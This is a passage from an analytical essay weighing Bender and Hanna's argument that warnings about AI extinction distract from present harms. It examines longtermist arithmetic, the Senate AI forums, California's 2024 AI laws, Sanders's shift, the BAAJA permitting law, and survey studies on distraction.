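The next step is to multiply the number of lives at stake by the change in the probability of extinction, which gives the expected number of lives saved. Bostrom had done this in a 2013 paper with a far more modest figure. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. The result depends enormously on who counts:

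| Who counts | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by one in a million | Cut in risk worth as much as saving everyone now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 × 10⁹ | 8,000 | From certain extinction to none |
| Future people on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion | About one in a million |
| Simulated people among the stars | 10⁵⁸ | 10⁵² | About one in 10⁴⁸ |

On the last row, lowering the risk by one part in 10⁴⁸ is worth as much as saving eight billion people from certain death, which no ordinary good deed can match. Doubting Bostrom's estimate hardly changes this, because giving it a one in a million chance of being right removes only six of the 58 zeros.

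The multiplication is correct, so a critic has to reject an assumption behind it. Simulated minds might not be conscious. Many philosophers also deny that creating a happy person is as good as saving one who already exists. A critic can also refuse to let tiny probabilities decide anything. Philosophers call this last problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets a man's wallet by promising him an astronomical reward.

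Brennan says that longtermist philosophers regard such arguments as undesirable paradoxes and often try to refute them, and that hardly anyone has rearranged their life around a one in a billion chance of dangerous AI. Gebru's experience suggests that the argument did have some appeal. More than ten years before the Truthdig event, an acquaintance back from an effective altruism conference told her that even a tiny chance of a superintelligence wanting to extinguish us made stopping it the most important task, because so many people would live in the future.

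Numbers this small are also no use as a practical guide. Nobody can measure a change of one part in 10⁴⁸, and teaching a child to read might alter the odds of extinction by more than that, in either direction. Brennan points out that people who are well fed, educated and free of malaria are better placed to meet future dangers. The arithmetic is therefore no good reason to neglect people now, but someone could still use it as an excuse, which is what worries Torres when they ask what would be ruled out if the end were paradise.

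However, people can fear extinction without considering the far future. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today, the expected toll would be 80 million people. Alexander argued in a 2022 post that longtermism and concern about existential risk rarely lead to different recommendations in practice. People who expect dangerous AI within a few decades fear for themselves and their families.

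Brennan reaches a similar conclusion using climate change, which the philosopher Toby Ord thinks has a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction. A longtermist who accepts that estimate should worry about the climate more than other people do. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is even more dangerous. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten. Brennan therefore calls the disagreement with Torres factual, which is true as long as the probabilities are that large. At one in a million, the first row of the table still gives 8,000 lives, which other good causes could match, and at one in 10¹⁸ only the longtermist has any reason to care.

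Ridiculing the figure of 10⁵⁸ people is therefore a fair reply to Gebru's acquaintance, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is likely. Torres, a former longtermist, rejects longtermism but still worries about technology. Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain to happen eventually if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate.

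## The extinction statement and the charge of distraction

Bender and Hanna's third argument does not depend on the first two. Even if the people who signed the extinction statement were sincere and had never heard of longtermism, their warning could still do damage by drawing attention away from people whom AI products are already hurting. The hosts made this case in an August 2023 opinion article for *Scientific American*, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The magazine printed a revised version the following February as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

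### The harms and the remedy

The article opens with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. The *New York Times* had reported that same month that Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking after a facial recognition program matched her to a suspect. Bender and Hanna then discuss discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English, and wage theft by software that manages workers.

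They then turn to text generators such as ChatGPT. These repeat the bigotry that the parrots paper had warned about and produce plausible falsehoods that make reliable information harder to find. Companies took the training data from artists and authors without paying them. Poorly paid contractors label disturbing material so that the systems can filter it out. Employers lay people off and rehire them at lower pay to correct the machine's output, a prospect that helped set off the 2023 Hollywood strikes.

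Many of the worst items on the list, including Woodruff's arrest, involve systems unlike GPT-4. Police forces, landlords and insurers were using face matching and automated scoring years before ChatGPT, and these programs need a tiny fraction of the computing power that GPT-4 does. A law aimed at the largest language models would not cover them.

The hosts also complain that too much of the research behind the warnings comes from corporate laboratories or from academics with industry funding. They call it "junk science" because outsiders cannot reproduce it, companies keep the details secret, and the tests lack construct validity. Their examples are the Sparks paper and OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data. Nobody outside the company could check that claim because OpenAI would not describe the data.

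The complaint about secrecy is fair, but it also counts against the hosts, because outsiders who cannot see the data cannot confirm that a model merely repeated them. Yet the *Scientific American* article states flatly that language models cannot reason and compares them to enormous Magic 8 Balls. That is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face.

Bender and Hanna ask policymakers to rely on independent research into what happens when institutions hand authority to automated systems, including the heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families. They don't name a specific law, but they dismiss the voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in summer 2023 as "toothless", and say that these hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones. The promises were indeed voluntary, but they included watermarks for synthetic media and research on bias, discrimination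 and privacy, so the second criticism is only partly right.

### Three premises

The charge of distraction rests on three premises:

1. The public's attention and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of that attention and time away from present harms.
3. Policies against extinction do little to reduce present harms.

If all three are true, people like Woodruff are worse off because of the warnings. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and colleagues reconstructed this distraction argument to evaluate it. They noted that scepticism about AI extinction had received little rigorous academic treatment, despite the press coverage. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a side in the dispute.

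None of the premises concerns how likely extinction is, so they could all be true even if AI were about to kill everybody. The argument can therefore show that warnings about extinction take attention away from other problems. To conclude that people should stop giving these warnings, Bender and Hanna also need their earlier claim that the danger is imaginary. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten could accept every premise and still think the warnings well justified. That person could also use the same argument to complain that talk of biased software distracts from extinction.

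The first premise is true in the sense that a senate has only so many days in session. But the share of those days that goes to AI is not fixed, and it has grown greatly since 2022. A senator who takes up AI because of a frightening statement may spend hours on it that would otherwise have gone to farm subsidies. Whether present harms then get more or less attention depends on what the senator does next, which is the subject of the second premise.

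### What lawmakers did with their time

The hosts' best-known example is the series of AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held behind closed doors between September and December 2023. Episode 22, recorded that December with the journalist Justin Hendrix, reviewed the year's congressional hearings on AI. The forums came up again in May 2026, in an episode on Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on AI and extinction. Sanders had told the panel that the Senate had held no serious discussions of the threat. Bender and Hanna replied that one of the nine forums had been entirely about it. Hanna thought it was the ninth, and recalled that Schumer had asked everyone for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

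They were right about the count. One forum, the eighth, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios"; the ninth was on national security. Apart from a general opening session, the others covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as health care and policing, elections, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright. Most of those subjects appear in the *Scientific American* article. Even the doomsday session included Janet Haven, whose institute, Data & Society, studies current harms, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who thinks fears of extinction are unfounded.

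Counting sessions is a crude measure, because people can bring up extinction in a meeting on something else, as Elon Musk did at the first forum. The roadmap that Schumer and three colleagues published after the series, in May 2024, is better evidence. Its most prominent request was at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development, and it disappointed both civil rights groups and people worried about extinction. If anything crowded out present harms in that process, it was more likely enthusiasm for the technology than concern about extinction.

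California is a better test because its legislature passes laws on AI. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. One of his objections, which fits the hosts' views, was that the bill went by a model's size and ignored whether anyone was using it to make high-stakes decisions.

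On the second premise, a year in which such a bill took up so much attention should have been a bad one for other AI legislation. But Newsom's office counted 17 bills on generative AI that he had signed in the previous thirty days. Among the AI laws California passed that year were these:

- AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.
- SB 942 requires large providers to mark synthetic images, video and audio.
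- SB 926 makes it a crime to distribute sexual deepfakes of a real person in order to cause distress.
- AB 2602 protects performers from contracts that sign away a digital replica of them in vague terms.
- SB 1120 stops health insurers from letting an algorithm alone decide that care is unnecessary.

These laws address complaints that Bender and Hanna made a year earlier. California also passed three laws on deepfakes in elections, though a federal judge later struck down two of them.

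One failed bill fits the hosts' argument better. AB 2930 would have required checks for discrimination in automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Amendments narrowed it to employment, and its author shelved it at the end of the session. It might have passed if SB 1047 had not existed, but lobbyists who spent the summer fighting SB 1047 may also have had less time to fight the other bills. The record shows only that a legislature can pass many laws on present harms in the same year that it considers a bill about catastrophe.

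Congress has also recently worked on both. A House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, and on the same day the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Sanders and the permitting bill

Sanders is the hosts' most painful example, because they admire him. Hanna said it was frustrating that he mentioned data centres and labour only in passing at the panel and spent most of the time on doom. She asked how his thinking on policy could have changed so quickly. Their guest Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy in Washington, had been asking around for an explanation, but nobody seemed to have one.

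But Maréchal also described a press conference that Sanders had held a few weeks before with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers. Apart from a few doomer phrases in his opening remarks, she thought it was excellent on how AI companies threaten workers. By then he had also proposed a federal moratorium on data centres. The notes to a podcast interview, *Nat Purser explains how progressives are thinking about AI* (2026), mention this proposal and his meetings with Eliezer Yudkowsky and other people who fear extinction. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that since the midterm elections he has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. He has plainly added extinction risk to his causes, but it is much harder to find a cause that he dropped.

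Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's hosts attacked leading Democrats in *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (November 2026). According to the show notes, voters had just rejected AI boosters and new data centres, and the party's leaders drew the wrong lesson. The reading list includes an article on a Democratic "brainstorm" about AI safety and criticism of BAAJA, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act.

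President Trump signed BAAJA, a law about building permits, on 3 December. It limits the length and scope of environmental reviews, restricts lawsuits against projects and protects permits that agencies have already issued (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). It also gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines. These rules apply to solar farms and gas pipelines, so the renewable and fossil fuel industries both supported the bill, while most environmental groups opposed it.

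Little of the bill's text concerns data centres, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*, still calls it very much a data centre bill because electricity is the biggest obstacle to building them. In the U.S. Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' announcement of the bill (2026), its sponsors promise that data centres will have to pay all the transmission costs they cause. Senator Martin Heinrich's office estimated that they would pay about $55 billion over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy, according to Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*.

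The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026), which the hosts put on their reading list, calls the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry and describes its protections for electricity customers as "token". It also objects that the bill takes away some of the few powers that states, towns and tribes have over technology companies.

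Whoever is right about the money, BAAJA is a poor example of distraction. Its main provisions concern permits and power lines, and business groups, energy companies and unions lobbied for it. Schumer and 14 other Democrats voted for it in the Senate, but most House Democrats voted against it and only 46 voted for it. Nothing in the votes suggests that fear of extinction helped it pass. If anything, people with that fear had a reason to oppose it, because computing power limits how fast companies can train larger models, and a law that speeds up building data centres works against a pause.

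### Surveys, searches and funding

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the second premise in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They published the results in PNAS as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about immediate problems such as bias, or about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

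The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not change concern about immediate harms, which should have fallen if the distraction argument held for individual readers. Participants in general were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had seen.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the premise, in which frightening stories push duller ones out of people's minds. They don't rule out a version in which the stories compete for news space and committee time. A person answering a survey can be very worried about two things at once, but an editor has to choose what goes on the front page, and a committee has to choose how to spend a free afternoon. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas the hosts are complaining about years of coverage.

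Erich Grunewald reviewed five kinds of evidence in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He looked at government policies adopted since extinction became a popular topic, internet searches, the Twitter followings of prominent critics of present harms, the funding of organisations that work on those harms, and the history of environmentalism, where worry about climate change might have displaced worry about other pollution. None showed a clear loss of attention to the older concerns. Biden's executive order of October 2023, for instance, dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers as well as dangerous models. Grunewald thought each kind of evidence inconclusive on its own, but concluded that attention to extinction had probably not reduced attention to present harms.

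His review can hardly separate the effect of the extinction statement from that of ChatGPT, which made everything to do with AI more prominent in 2023. Even if interest in biased algorithms held steady or rose that year, it might have risen further without the statement. Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem in their experiments by assigning headlines at random, but they measured only what people said in a survey.

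Neither work measures how legislators and their staff spend their time. Someone could try to find out by coding the transcripts of hearings before and after May 2023, or by asking staff which bills they set aside. Until then, the hosts' strongest version of the second premise remains a guess. The anecdotes they have offered for it mostly count against it when checked.

### Whether to accept the allies

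Max Tegmark told Sanders's panel that a "Bernie to Bannon coalition" against superintelligence had formed within a few months, referring to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Maréchal thinks progressives should stay out of it. On the episode with Bender and Hanna, she said that progressives in Washington assumed they could work with effective altruists because effective altruists are at odds with the technology billionaires on the right. She added that this assumption was convenient because effective altruists were spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks.

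Her deeper objection was that talk of a superintelligence taking control diverts blame from the people who build, sell and profit from AI. People who fear extinction like to compare AI with nuclear weapons, she argued, but nobody discusses a bomb as though it made its own decisions. Hanna made a related point about Tegmark, who wants the "great upsides" of AI without the dystopia. She took this to mean that he would not object to a few companies holding enormous power as long as they stopped short of superintelligence.

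Hanna's point is serious for anybody choosing long-term allies. A coalition that agrees only on banning superintelligence could win its ban and leave facial recognition unchanged. SB 1047 shows how this might happen. The bill would not have helped Woodruff, because its threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have excluded the program that led police to her, and its liability rules started at mass casualties or half a billion dollars in damage. The third premise is correct for laws of this kind.

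Other measures would help with both kinds of harm. A rule that makes developers pay for the damage their systems do can cover both a defamed teacher and a company hacked by an AI agent. It also answers Maréchal's objection about blame, since a court can hold a company responsible without deciding whether its software has a mind. If developers disclosed their training data, outsiders could check the claims that the *Scientific American* article calls untestable, including those about dangerous abilities. Whistleblower protections work the same way whether employees report faked safety tests or stolen wages.

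Audits for different harms overlap less than their supporters often suggest. Checking whether a model can break into computers reveals nothing about whether a landlord's software rejects black tenants. But both audits require a legal right to inspect a company's systems and a regulator who can act on the findings, and once a legislature has created these for one purpose, it can much more easily extend them to the other.

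Bender accepted some of this when she backed the pause letter's demands for watermarks and liability. People can vote for the same bill without sharing a theory of AI, or even respecting each other much. Maréchal conceded that after enough time listening to the tech right, it can be refreshing to hear from people who think mass death is bad. She sees a risk when the coalition has to give something up to pass a bill. If its money comes mainly from people who fear extinction, it is likely to drop protections for tenants and workers first.
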